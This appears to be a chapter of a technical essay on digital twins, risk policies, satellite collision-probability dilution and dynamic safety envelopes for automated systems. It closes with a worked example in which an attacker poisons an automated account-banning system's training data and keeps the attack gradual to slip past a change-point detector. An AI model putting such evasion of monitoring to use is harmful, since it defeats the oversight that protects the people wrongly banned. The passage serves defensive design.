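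For the stiffness, calibration produces a range of values with a probability for each, and the twin has to carry this uncertainty into its later predictions. Kapteyn and colleagues do this with a *probabilistic graphical model*, a diagram in which each node is a quantity and each arrow is a dependence with a probability rule attached. The diagram has the same nodes at every time step: the physical state, the sensor data, the digital state, the predicted quantities of interest, the control action and a reward that scores the result. Two of the rules do most of the work:

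p(d_t | d_{t−1}, u_{t−1}, o_t) and p(q_t | d_t)

The first gives the probability of each digital state d at time t, given the previous state, the last action u and the new readings o. The second gives the probability of each value of q, here the strain in the wing, given the digital state. The bending test left some uncertainty about the wing's stiffness, which widens the range of predicted strain in flight. To predict, the software extends the diagram from the present to the prediction horizon, without sensor data.

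The flight itself was simulated. The aircraft made a series of turns, each at 2g or 3g (with lift equal to two or three times its weight). A 3g turn is shorter but more likely to worsen the damage. The digital twin used noisy readings from 24 strain gauges to estimate how much stiffness each damaged region had lost, in steps of 20 percentage points. Before the mission, the planning software calculated a rule: fly 3g turns until the loss in the first region reaches 60 percent, then fly 2g turns. The rule left out the second region because damage there hardly affected the wing's strength.

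Kapteyn and colleagues deliberately made the damage develop differently from the twin's forecast. The aircraft still switched to gentle turns within two time steps of when the true damage required it, which is encouraging if the wing can survive two more steep turns. The mismatch was mild, though, because it concerned only how damage grew in two regions that the twin already represented. The digital state could not have represented a crack anywhere else. Kapteyn and colleagues list this problem, which they call model inadequacy, among the main limitations of the approach.

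### Planning with pessimistic probabilities

The planning rule depends on how likely each kind of turn is to cause damage. Engineers usually fix these probabilities in advance from old logs or design documents, but Tezzele, Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive planning for risk-aware predictive digital twins*, learn them during the flight. Let q be the chance that a turn raises the damage by one step. Their initial belief about q is a beta distribution, a curve over 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. After n turns, k of which caused damage, α becomes α + k and β becomes β + n − k. The update takes two additions, so a small onboard computer can do it at every step.

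The planner then has to turn the curve into a single number. Tezzele and colleagues use the *conditional value at risk*, the average over the worst part of the distribution, in their case the worst quarter. Unlike the most likely value of q, it takes into account the possibility that turns are much more dangerous than they seem. For gentle turns they start with α = 2 and β = 66, which makes the most likely value of q 1.5 percent and the average of the worst quarter 5.8 percent. Thirty gentle turns without damage would lower that average to 4.0 percent, so the planner starts out cautious and becomes less so as evidence accumulates.

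In a simulated delivery mission of 40 steps, the true probabilities were 3 percent for gentle turns and 10 percent for aggressive ones. Replanning after every step reduced the mission's cost by 22 percent. A second mission, planned with the most likely values, saved almost the same amount, but it used different starting beliefs and a different true probability, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the caution adds to the cost. Two missions are also too few to show how many failures the caution prevents.

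Tezzele and colleagues also explain that if even a gentle turn can damage the wing, a plan can guarantee that the wing won't fail only when the mission has fewer steps than the wing has damage levels left before failure. On longer missions, no forward-invariant set exists, and the planner can only trade the probability of failure against time.

### The last time to decide

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, use the term *last time to decide* for the latest moment an action can begin and still take effect before the deadline, which is the deadline minus the action's lead time. In their example, an overloaded power line expands as it heats, and the operator has to intervene early enough to prevent protective equipment from disconnecting it.

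A transformer, which changes the voltage of the electricity passing through it, has a similar problem. Suppose its temperature is 80 °C when the load on it rises, and its limit is 100 °C. Under the new load it would eventually settle at a final temperature T_f. In a simple model, it closes 63 percent of the remaining gap every 30 minutes, a period called the time constant, τ. The temperature after t minutes is

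T(t) = T_f − (T_f − 80)·e^(−t/τ)

Setting T(t) to 100 and solving for t gives the time until it reaches the limit:

t = τ·ln((T_f − 80) / (T_f − 100))

If T_f is 120 °C, this is 30 × ln(40/20), or 20.8 minutes. If moving load to another transformer takes 10 minutes, the latest time to decide is 10.8 minutes after the load rises.

| Final temperature | Time to reach 100 °C | Last time to decide | Temperature at that moment |
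| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 °C | 33.0 min | 23.0 min | 96.0 °C |
| 120 °C | 20.8 min | 10.8 min | 92.1 °C |
| 130 °C | 15.3 min | 5.3 min | 88.1 °C |

The forecast depends far more on the final temperature than on the present one. If the transformer is really at 82 °C instead of 80 °C, it reaches the limit a minute and a half sooner, but if the final temperature is 130 °C instead of 120 °C, it gets there five and a half minutes sooner. The final temperature depends on the load, the weather and the cooling, so a better thermometer would barely improve the forecast.

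It would also be hard to tell the three cases apart in time. After five minutes the transformer is at 84.6, 86.1 or 87.7 °C, and a sensor with an error of a degree or two can't reliably separate these. In the hottest case, the deadline for deciding is about 20 seconds later. Suppose the twin gives probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent to the three final temperatures. Acting at 5.3 minutes is early enough in all three cases, but waiting until 10.8 minutes has a 25 percent chance of being too late. The twin can supply these probabilities, but the risk policy has to set which ones justify moving the load.

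The calculation also shows when a twin can let a person take part in the decision again. With 23 minutes to spare, an operator can look into the cause and call a colleague. But if the operator needs four minutes to understand the warning, the effective lead time is 14 minutes, which leaves 1.3 minutes in the hottest case. Grid operators therefore plan some actions in advance and keep faster ones in reserve for unforeseen problems, as Mussi and colleagues describe.

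### What supervisors can adjust

Supervisors can adjust several settings that affect the twin's warnings, and almost all of them trade missed warnings for false ones. One setting is which parameters the twin can update while it runs. Kapteyn and colleagues fixed the wing's stiffness and masses after calibration and let only the two damage values vary. Estimating only two values takes less data, but the twin can then only attribute unexpected readings to damage, so ice on the wing might cause a false warning. Adding a parameter for ice would help, but the twin would have to estimate one more value from the same 24 gauges, which already gave little information about the second damaged region.

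The error variances that engineers assign to the model and the sensors determine how much the twin relies on each. Many estimators take a weighted average of the model's prediction and the sensor's reading. If a transformer's model predicts 90 °C and its sensor reads 94 °C, an error variance of 1 for the model and 4 for the sensor moves the estimate a fifth of the way to the reading, to 90.8 °C. Swapping the variances moves it four-fifths of the way, to 93.2 °C. Giving the sensor more weight makes the estimate respond faster to a failed cooling fan, but also makes it more sensitive to faulty readings.

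The prediction horizon has to be longer than the lead time. If an action takes 10 minutes, a 10-minute horizon gives a warning only when the action must begin, which leaves no time to consider it. A longer horizon warns earlier but less precisely. In the delivery mission, each aggressive turn had a 10 percent chance of reducing the stiffness of a region of the wing by 10 percentage points. The expected loss is 10 points over ten such turns, with a standard deviation of about 9, and 40 points over forty turns, with a standard deviation of about 19. An alarm that goes off whenever the limit falls within the likely range will go off more often at the longer horizon, and more of those alarms will be false.

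An alarm margin is the distance from the limit at which a warning starts. A fixed alarm at 88 °C would sound just early enough if the transformer's final temperature were 130 °C, but nearly 14 minutes before anyone needed to act if it were 110 °C. It would also sound for a transformer that was going to settle harmlessly at 95 °C. Raising the alarm to 92 °C removes some of these nuisance warnings, but it then sounds almost three minutes too late in the 130 °C case. Unlike a fixed alarm, the twin can adjust the margin to the final temperature it predicts.

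A more detailed twin also takes longer to run, and it has to finish its calculations while the result still matters. Engineers therefore often replace the full physical model with a faster approximation, and some newer designs let a software agent choose the model at run time. Chen and colleagues observe that developers usually judge such approximations by their predictive accuracy offline, not by the decisions that result. This is a poor test for a safety function, because an approximation can be accurate on average and still be several degrees off near 100 °C, where the transformer seldom operates and an error matters most.

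### Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification

The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a chapter in a US report on research needs, distinguishes three kinds of check. *Verification* tests whether the program solves the model's equations correctly. *Validation* assesses how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. *Uncertainty quantification* estimates how far off the predictions could be and how much each source of error contributes.

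For the transformer, verification would catch a mistake in the logarithm. A program that passes verification can still fail validation, which would test whether a real transformer warms up along a single curve with a 30-minute time constant. The test would probably show that the oil and the windings warm at different rates, so the single curve may be acceptable for a forecast over an hour but not for one over two minutes. Uncertainty quantification would replace the single final temperature with a range.

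*Cardiovascular Digital Twins from Physics Based to Data Driven Approaches* (2026) distinguishes variability that nobody can remove, such as measurement noise, from uncertainty that more data could reduce, such as an unknown parameter. Confusing the two leads to misplaced confidence. More measurements can narrow the estimate of a transformer's time constant, but they won't make tomorrow's electricity demand certain. *Quantifying and Attributing Submodel Uncertainty in Stochastic Simulation Models and Digital Twins* (2026) traces the uncertainty in a forecast to individual parts of the model, so engineers can see where better data would be worth paying for.

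The cardiovascular review also recommends validation at both the group and individual levels, because a model may predict the average patient well and a particular patient badly. The same is true of machines, which also change over time. The National Academies point out that a physical system may enter states far from any its engineers considered when they first verified the model, and that new sensors or model updates can undermine an earlier validation. A certificate issued before the twin goes into service therefore goes out of date. The National Academies' full report, *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), lists continual validation and prediction outside the conditions covered by the data among the areas that still need research.

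### What operating records can't certify

The natural way to validate a twin, comparing its predictions with years of operating records, can mislead. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which engineers test a twin of one make of car on records from a fleet. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but sends a car with old pads into a skid. The drivers know roughly how old their pads are, so those with old pads avoid braking hard. The records do not include the age of the pads. Hard braking looks effective in the data because almost all the cars that braked hard had new pads. A twin that treats every car as if it had new pads will match the records better than a twin that gets the old pads right.

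Statisticians call this *confounding*, meaning that something missing from the records influenced both the action and its outcome. Cornish and colleagues call a twin *interventionally correct* if, for every starting state and every sequence of actions, its predicted outcomes have the same distribution as the real outcomes would. They then use a standard result from causal inference to show that if the people in the records sometimes did something other than a given sequence of actions, no number of those records can determine what that sequence would have led to. Whenever somebody chose a different action, the outcome of the given sequence is missing. An analyst can fill in the missing outcomes in several ways that all fit the records but give different results for that sequence.

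This matters a great deal when a machine takes over from people, because the records come from the period when people were in charge. An engineer might put off raising the load on a transformer because one of its fans sounds wrong, so the company's records will contain mostly load increases that went well. An automatic controller without a microphone will raise the load in the cases where the engineer held back, and the twin has no data on those cases.

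The result has exceptions, because confounding can't occur if chance decided the actions, as in a randomised trial, or if the recorded state and the action fully determine the outcome. Cornish and colleagues accept that the second condition may be reasonable for some low-level physics and engineering. It is more plausible for a twin of a wing than for a twin of a patient. Kapteyn and colleagues calibrated their wing twin with a load at the tip, then used the equations of elasticity to predict strain under quite different loads. Physics justifies that step, which records alone could not, but only while the wing behaves elastically, and a badly damaged wing may not.

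Records can still show that a twin is wrong. Suppose an outcome is measured from 0 to 1, operators took a certain action in 80 percent of comparable cases, and the average outcome in those cases was 0.5. Nobody knows what the action would have done in the other 20 percent, but each result would have been between 0 and 1. If operators had taken the action in every case, the average would therefore have been between 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, whatever the hidden factors were. A twin that predicts 0.7 for that average must be wrong. If operators took the action in only 10 percent of cases, the range runs from 0.05 to 0.95, so the records rule out only the most extreme predictions. If they never took it, the records alone can't rule out any prediction.

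Cornish and colleagues extended this reasoning to sequences of actions and applied it to Pulse, an open-source simulator of human physiology. Using the hospital records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis, they tested 1,442 hypotheses about 14 measurements over the first four hours of care. They found errors in 10 of the 14 measurements, with at most a 5 percent chance of even one false rejection. Pulse underestimated blood chloride and skin temperature and overestimated sodium and glucose. Simply comparing the simulated and recorded averages would have been misleading, because the test rejected the twin in one case where they were close but not in another where they were further apart. One limitation of the method is that it assumes the patients in the records behave like those the twin will later be used for.

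### Testing predictions that could fail

De Domenico, d'Andrea and colleagues (2026) argue in *A digital twin should make a risky claim* that the term "digital twin" is losing its scientific meaning. They say it should refer to a computational model that people can update, test against intervention and show to fail, so being a detailed replica isn't enough.

The most direct test is a planned intervention. Engineers could raise the transformer's load on a cool morning, when it has spare capacity, and see whether the temperature follows the forecast. Because they choose the time for reasons unrelated to the sound of the fan, the test avoids that confounding. The bending and vibration tests on the drone's wing were interventions too. But planned tests usually stay well inside the limits, since few companies would overheat a working transformer to see how it behaves. The predictions that matter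 most for safety are therefore likely to be the least tested.

*Shadow running* is safer. The twin runs beside the real system and logs its forecasts and recommendations while people or an older controller stay in charge. Chen and colleagues describe a related practice for updates, running a new version of the model in parallel before anyone uses it. Shadow running helps find slow software, missing data and poor forecasts of what the current operators do. It can't show what would have happened if the operators had followed a recommendation they rejected, so the result about operating records applies here too.

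The remaining option is to keep comparing predictions with live data. At each time step, Kapteyn and colleagues calculate the average gap between measured and predicted strain across the 24 gauges and divide it by the typical sensor noise. Noise alone would produce a result of about 1, while a result of 5 means the model or a sensor is wrong. Unlike a test before deployment, this check covers new circumstances, but only once the system is already in them.

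Such comparisons can detect *drift*, a growing difference between the twin and the system, and updating can often correct it. *Darpan* (2026), a twin for computing tasks spread over several sites, was tested with sudden, unannounced losses of processor and network capacity. After the changes, a twin that kept its original model had an average prediction error of 79.1 percent, compared with 20.3 percent for the adaptive twin. A much simpler method, which only averaged the eight most recent runs, had an error of 23.9 percent, so most of the benefit seems to come from updating at all.

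Deciding when drift has occurred is harder. A detector that checks every second, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm each time, will raise about 86 false alarms a day. *OpenTwin* (2026), a twin for mobile phone networks, avoids this by keeping a running score of the evidence for a change. While nothing has changed, the score does not grow on average. If the alarm threshold is 100, the probability of a false alarm at any time before the next reset is at most 1 percent, however often the software checks. Detection is usually delayed somewhat while the evidence builds up. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) notes that detectors based on prediction error can also be late when drift is gradual, because the errors do not rise at once.

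Updating can even hide a fault. Suppose the transformer's thermometer slowly drifts until it reads 5 °C too low. An adaptive twin will adjust its parameters to fit a cooler transformer, and its predictions will keep matching the readings. If the true final temperature is 120 °C, the twin will put the last time to decide at 19.4 minutes instead of 10.8. At 19.4 minutes, the transformer is less than a minute and a half from its limit, but the action takes ten minutes.

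Some physical laws make this kind of error easier to detect. Avila (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, studied how an attacker could mislead a twin of Melbourne's pedestrian traffic by falsifying sensor counts. People who enter a street have to leave it, so a false count at one sensor conflicts with the flows around it. With this rule, the worst error an attacker could cause fell by 54 percent when one sensor was compromised, but by only 19 percent when a third of the sensors were.

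## How a risk policy is written in advance

The risk policy determines whether a 25 percent chance of acting too late to protect a transformer is acceptable. Engineers write risk policies in several mathematical forms, which can permit different actions given the same probabilities.

### Five rules for one cold night

Suppose the grower has two heaters for a freezing night. The main heater warms the greenhouse evenly but has a 0.5 percent chance of failing, which would kill the whole crop, worth €100,000. The spare heater never fails, but it is weak and leaves a 4 percent chance of losing the seedlings by the door, worth €5,000. Running both uses more fuel but removes the risk. In the table, L is the frost damage in euros.

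| Rule | Formula | Limit | Main heater | Spare heater | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard ban | L = 0 in every case considered | No damage | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Chance constraint | P(L > 0) ≤ p | p = 1% a night | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Risk budget | p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≤ B | B = 20% a winter | 40 nights | 5 nights | Every night |
| Conditional value at risk | Average L in the worst 5% of cases ≤ c | c = €5,000 | Forbidden (€10,000) | Allowed (€4,000) | Allowed |
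| Worst case over plausible distributions | Largest E_Q[L] over all Q in a set ≤ c | c = €1,000 | Forbidden (€1,500) | Allowed (€600) | Allowed |

The chance constraint allows the main heater and forbids the spare one, while the limit on conditional value at risk does the opposite. A chance constraint counts how often damage occurs and ignores its size, so losing the crop counts the same as losing a tray of seedlings. The formulas that Tezzele and colleagues use for their drone make the difference exact. The *value at risk*, VaR₁₋α, is the smallest loss t for which P(L ≤ t) ≥ 1 − α. The conditional value at risk averages this over the whole tail:

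CVaR₁₋α = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR₁₋ₜ dt

With α at 5 percent, the main heater's value at risk is zero, because nothing goes wrong on 99.5 percent of nights. Its conditional value at risk is (0.5 × €100,000 + 4.5 × €0) / 5, or €10,000. A chance constraint amounts to a limit on the value at risk, so it misses rare disasters.

The last rule in the table allows for errors in the estimated probabilities. With only a few winters of records, the grower may suspect that the true chances are up to three times the estimates. The rule then applies the limit to the least favourable distribution Q in that range. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a game in which a controller minimises cost and an adversary maximises the loss. The adversary may be nature, an attacker or a change in conditions. The answer depends heavily on how much freedom the adversary has. If the grower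 allowed for chances six times the estimates, the spare heater's figure would rise to €1,200 and the rule would forbid it too.

A hard ban requires no probabilities, but it may rule out every available action. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) note in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* that any car on the road has to accept some residual risk of collision, so a ban on all such risk would prevent the car from ever setting off.

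### Thresholds and totals

The main heater meets the chance constraint every night, but if the nights are independent, the chance of at least one failure over a 90-night winter is 1 − 0.995⁹⁰, or 36 percent. A risk budget limits the sum of the nightly chances. That sum can't be smaller than the chance of at least one failure, so the grower doesn't have to assume that the nights are independent. After 40 nights on the main heater, the budget is used up and both heaters have to run. A budget also lets the grower save risk for the nights when fuel is most expensive, provided the forecast of the number of cold nights is about right.

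The same arithmetic matters far more for satellites, whose operators usually set a threshold for the probability of collision at each close approach. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of collisions over a million close approaches could be as high as 100. With SpaceX's threshold for its Starlink satellites, 3 in 10 million, it would be at most 0.3.

In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman combined the estimated collision probabilities for the Hubble Space Telescope's encounters from 2021 to 2024 as 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − Pₙ), which gave a total of about 0.012. Hubble cannot manoeuvre, but they calculated that if it could, deciding a day ahead to avoid every encounter above 1 in 10,000 would have reduced the total by only 32 percent. The remaining two-thirds or so of the estimated risk came from encounters that were each below that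 threshold.

### How a poor estimate can look safe

Adding up risks makes sense only if the individual estimates mean what they seem to mean. Suppose tracking data put two satellites a distance d apart at their closest approach. They collide if the true distance is less than R, the sum of their radii. If the position error has the same standard deviation σ in each direction, and σ is much larger than R, the collision probability is roughly the error density at distance d multiplied by the area of a circle of radius R:

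P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Let the collision radius R be 10 metres and the predicted miss distance d be 200 metres, with a rule that the satellite must manoeuvre if the collision probability P exceeds 1 in 10,000. If the position uncertainty σ is 50 metres, P is about 7 in a million, because the tracking is good enough to show a miss. At 141 metres, P is 9 in 10,000 and the satellite has to move. At 1,000 metres, P drops to 5 in 100,000 and no manoeuvre is required, although the operator now knows much less about where the satellite will pass. P peaks when σ equals d/√2. Beyond that point, P falls because the possible positions are spread over a wider area and fewer of them lie inside the 10-metre circle. Engineers call this *probability dilution*.

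Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, accept the arithmetic but object to how operators use it. If a badly controlled thruster pushed a satellite off a collision course in a random direction, a larger push really would make a collision less likely. Poor tracking, by contrast, adds error to the estimates without changing the satellites' paths.

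The formula also gives the share of real collisions that a threshold misses. If two satellites are heading for a direct hit, tracking errors still produce an estimated distance d, and exp(−d²/2σ²) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. P therefore falls below a threshold T with probability 2Tσ²/R², or with certainty if that number is more than 1.

| Position error σ | P at an estimated 200 m | Direct hits missed with T = 1 in 10,000 |
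| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 m | 7 in a million | 0.5% |
| 141 m | 9 in 10,000 | 4% |
| 1,000 m | 5 in 100,000 | 100% |

With errors of 1,000 metres, even an estimated distance of zero gives a P of only 5 in 100,000, which is below the threshold of 1 in 10,000, so no tracking result could trigger a manoeuvre. In *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025) simulated direct hits with errors of 100 metres, and 2 percent of their 10,000 predictions fell below the threshold, as the formula predicts. In that case, an operator who assumed that the chance of missing a collision was 1 in 10,000 would underestimate it by a factor of 200.

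Lowering the threshold helps, but protection still varies with tracking quality. Morris and colleagues calculated the average detection rate for each of three NASA satellites over its real encounters, again with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and decisions made a day ahead. The same rule would catch 71 percent of direct hits on Terra and 70 percent on NOAA 20, but only 39 percent on the Fermi telescope.

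### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues trace dilution to a basic property of probabilities, which is that they add up to 1. Whatever an analyst does not assign to "collision" goes automatically to "no collision", even when the data are too poor to support either. Their *false confidence theorem* generalises this. It covers any method that turns data into a bounded probability density over an unknown quantity θ. For any true value of θ, and any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ but for which

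Pr(Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≥ p

Bel(A) is the probability that the method assigns to A, and Pr refers to repeated draws of the data. In other words, some false statement will almost always receive high confidence. The proof uses a region around the true value of θ that is so small that the method rarely gives it a probability above α. The statement that θ lies outside this region is false, but the method almost always gives it a probability of at least 1 − α.

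Satellite operators use such a statement, because "no collision" means that the true position is outside a 10-metre circle. It looks contrived because people rarely ask whether a quantity lies outside one tiny region. Martin (2024) shows in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* that the problem affects, roughly, statements that θ lies outside some convex set, such as a circle.

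Other statisticians accept the satellite example but dispute how much else the theorem discredits. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, keep a probability distribution but calibrate it so that its error rates hold over repeated data. They simulated two satellites barely on a collision course, with a true distance of 1.99 and an R of 2. As the noise grew, the standard method assigned more confidence to a miss. Their *confidence distribution* assigned more than 95 percent confidence to a miss in only 5 percent of data sets. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) reports that the statisticians who proved the theorem replied that it covers this distribution too. The paper argues that it does not, because the distribution places a lump of probability on a single value and so has no bounded density.

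*Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) attributes false confidence to the prior, the distribution an analyst assumes before seeing the data. Morris and colleagues explain that the standard calculation treats every position on an infinite plane as equally likely, so a miss is nearly certain from the start. Martin (2023), in *Fisher's underworld and the behavioral-statistical reliability balance in scientific inference*, disagrees and blames unjustified precision instead. But *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) concedes that false confidence disappears if the prior probabilities are real.

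A collision estimate can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deciding when to move. Suppose a fleet has a million encounters, each with a position error of 1,000 metres and an estimated collision probability of 5 in 100,000. If the true positions are spread evenly, the estimate is correct as a frequency, and about 50 of the encounters will end in collision. A policy of moving only when the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000 would prevent none of them, because every estimate is below that threshold.

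### The price of a stricter test

Balch and colleagues propose drawing a region around each satellite that contains its true position with known confidence, and manoeuvring whenever two regions overlap. They calculate that with regions of four standard deviations, this rule would fail to flag at most 0.227 percent of collisions. In *Space Oddity?*, Elkantassi and Davison (2021) propose a statistical test that assumes a collision and calculates how often tracking errors would produce an estimate at least this far from one. For a direct hit, this probability is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the estimated miss distance and σ is the tracking error. In the 200-metre example, it is 0.0003, 0.37 and 0.98 for errors of 50, 141 and 1,000 metres, so poorer data always make it harder to rule out a collision.

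Both methods call for many more manoeuvres. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of threshold on about 75,000 encounters from NASA. The current rule, a collision probability of at least 1 in 10,000, flagged 315 of them, while the test with the same threshold flagged 11,576. With its threshold raised to 10 percent, the test would still catch about 90 percent of direct hits whatever the tracking error, but it flagged 5,246 encounters, almost 17 times as many as the current rule.

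Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, defend NASA's practice of presuming a miss until good evidence points to a collision. They argue that with poor data, nobody can be sure that a manoeuvre will improve safety. They add that operators already accept a much larger risk, since about 92 percent of the debris that could disable a satellite in low orbit is too small to track. The first argument is strong, but the second seems weaker for an operator deciding about a tracked object, because the risk from untracked debris does not make an avoidable collision any less damaging.

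Their operational figures are harder to rebut. For satellites at 600 to 800 kilometres, the current rule required about one manoeuvre a year when decisions were made half a day ahead. A rule based on overlapping regions of three standard deviations would have required 75 a year. Another correction, which replaces a diluted collision probability with its peak value for the same estimated distance, would have added about one manoeuvre a year.

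The correction adds little burden partly because it catches few direct hits when tracking is at its worst. The peak probability is R²/(e·d²), where d is the estimated miss distance and e is about 2.718. For an R of 10 metres, it exceeds 1 in 10,000 only if d is below about 607 metres. With tracking errors of 1,000 metres, only 17 percent of direct hits would produce an estimate that close.

### Choosing the acceptable level

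Elkantassi and colleagues observe that the usual thresholds for satellite manoeuvres evolved with little formal thought about how to set them. *Cost-benefit analysis* sets the threshold at C/V, where C is the cost of a manoeuvre and V is the loss it would prevent. A €2,000 manoeuvre that protects a €100 million satellite is therefore worth making when the probability of losing the satellite is above 2 in 100,000.

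The threshold depends on whose losses are counted. Hejduk and Snow point out that operators concentrate on their own satellites, although debris from a collision threatens everyone's. If damage to others brings the total loss to €1 billion, the threshold falls to 2 in a million.

British safety regulators use a stricter principle, *as low as reasonably practicable*. Even after meeting a threshold, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. If "grossly" means ten times, the satellite should move when the risk exceeds 2 in 10 million. As safeguards get cheaper, the principle requires operators to reduce the risk further. A machine can't interpret "grossly" in the fast loop, so people have to turn it into a number in advance.

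A policy can base its risk threshold on human performance, which avoids putting a price on harm. Geisslinger and colleagues suggest the present safety of human drivers as a first guide for cars, but expect the public to demand something considerably safer. A human accident rate is also awkward to convert into a threshold for each plan. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume one death per million hours of driving. A car that replans ten times a second makes 36 billion plans in that time, so each plan could carry an average fatal risk of about 3 in 100 billion. The real allowance is somewhat larger because successive plans mostly face the same hazards, but nobody could check a digital twin's risk estimates near that level.

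### Dividing risk among the people exposed

A limit on total risk does not determine who bears it. Geisslinger and colleagues built a planner that samples many possible paths for a car and calculates each road user's risk on each path. This risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. Harm runs from 0 to 1, and a model fitted to US crash data estimates it from factors such as speed, mass and the angle of impact. The planner uses a path above the *maximum acceptable risk* only if it has no better option, and it then chooses by risk alone, ignoring comfort and travel time.

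The planner compares paths by adding up several measures for each, including the average risk, the average difference between people's risks, and the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. It gives less weight to the risk to people who are responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule.

These principles can conflict. Suppose a car can pass close to a cyclist, with a risk of 0.004 to the cyclist and none to its passenger. It can also swing out towards an oncoming lorry, with a risk of 0.002 to the cyclist and 0.0024 to the passenger. The close pass has the lower average risk, 0.0020 against 0.0022, but the wide pass shares the risk far more equally. If hitting the lorry would cause a harm of 0.8 and hitting the cyclist 0.4, minimising the greatest possible harm would also mean choosing the close pass.

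The planner ignores the probability of the greatest harm and compensates by raising that harm to a power. With equal weights and nobody at fault, it would choose the close pass if the exponent were 25 and the wide pass if the exponent were 26. A supervisor could easily approve an exponent without realising that it determines who bears the risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios and compared it with one that minimised only the car's own risk. The highest risks to other road users were lower with their planner, especially for pedestrians and cyclists, while the car's own risk was about the same. But the harm to other road users in the simulated crashes was similar under both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. They used equal weights only as an example, and leave the public to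 agree on the weights and the maximum acceptable risk.

### What a usable policy contains

*Assured Autonomy*, by Dai and colleagues, proposes that a system's autonomy grow only when every safeguard has a measurable signal, an action fixed in advance and a named owner for escalation. A policy also needs a risk threshold, a method for calculating the risk, a fallback state and an expiry date.

The satellites that Hejduk and Snow studied at 600 to 800 kilometres each had about 700 recorded encounters per year. If an operator will accept at most 1 expected collision per 1,000 satellite-years, and R is 10 metres, a policy might read as follows.

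| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Threshold | A collision probability of 1.4 in a million per encounter, which is 1 in 1,000 divided by 700 |
| Estimator | The formula for P, with the latest tracking data; valid only if σ is below 600 m, which limits missed direct hits to about 1% |
| Response | Manoeuvre 12 hours before closest approach, after checking the new path for other encounters |
| Fallback state | If σ is 600 m or more, stay in the present orbit and request more tracking |
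| Escalation | Call the duty engineer 24 hours before closest approach if σ is still too large or no safe manoeuvre exists |
| Expiry date | After 12 months, or as soon as encounters exceed 700 a year |

The dispute over whether to presume a hit or a miss is about which fallback state should apply when the estimator isn't valid. This operator presumes a miss but gives an engineer half a day to overrule that presumption. A car at motorway speed can't wait for an engineer's decision, so its policy would need a fallback that the car can reach without human help.

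The expiry date matters because the right threshold depends on traffic. At 350 to 500 kilometres, Hejduk and Snow's satellites had about 1,300 encounters a year. At that rate, the same threshold would allow almost twice the accepted total. If traffic at the higher altitude grew to that level, the fleet could exceed its limit even if every encounter complied with the policy.

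## Designs that combine envelope, twin and risk policy

A satellite operator can leave a risk policy unchanged for a year because traffic in orbit grows slowly. In other systems the right limits may change within days or minutes, and the people who set them have to update them without going back to approving each action. Three designs address this problem: a "dynamic" safety envelope from 2018, the gatekeeper of a British research programme, and a framework for AI agents in power grids. All three are proposals, with no reported trial of a complete design outside a simulator, although engineers have tested some of the parts on real machines.

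### Limits that people revise at their own pace

Engineers can prove limits such as the RSS following distance only when they know how the system moves. A market circuit breaker does not require this knowledge, because it halts trading after a price moves by a set amount. But it offers much less assurance, since that amount is unrelated to what makes a market unstable, and some kinds of algorithmic manipulation continue despite it.

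Manheim's dynamic safety envelope lies between the two. Its limits depend on changes in conditions that software detects. People can help revise the limits because broad changes usually happen more slowly than the system's individual decisions.

Manheim's example is a platform that automatically bans accounts for spreading propaganda and learns from live data. An attacker who wanted certain innocent users banned could run bots that the software correctly bans, but whose messages train it to mistake those users for bots. A *change-point detector*, a statistical test for a shift in the pattern of data, could detect the change in the bots' behaviour. The software could then pause for a review, or continue but leave the suspicious messages out of its training data. Reviewers would have time to check other sources, which might show that the change was part of a wider trend and not an attack. The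 platform could also require human review before banning certain types of account.

This small design contains an envelope (which accounts the software may ban), a model (what bots normally do) and a risk policy (stop when the data no longer fit the model). An attacker can exploit it by making the change gradual. Suppose the detector looks only at the number of bans, which averages 200 a day with a standard deviation of 14. Each day it adds the number of bans minus 210 to a running total, which cannot fall below zero, and it stops the software when the total reaches 60. False alarms would be years apart. An attack that adds 40 wrongful bans a day would set off the detector after two or three days, or about 100 wrongful bans. An attack that adds only 8 a day would last about seven weeks on average and cause about 400 wrongful bans.

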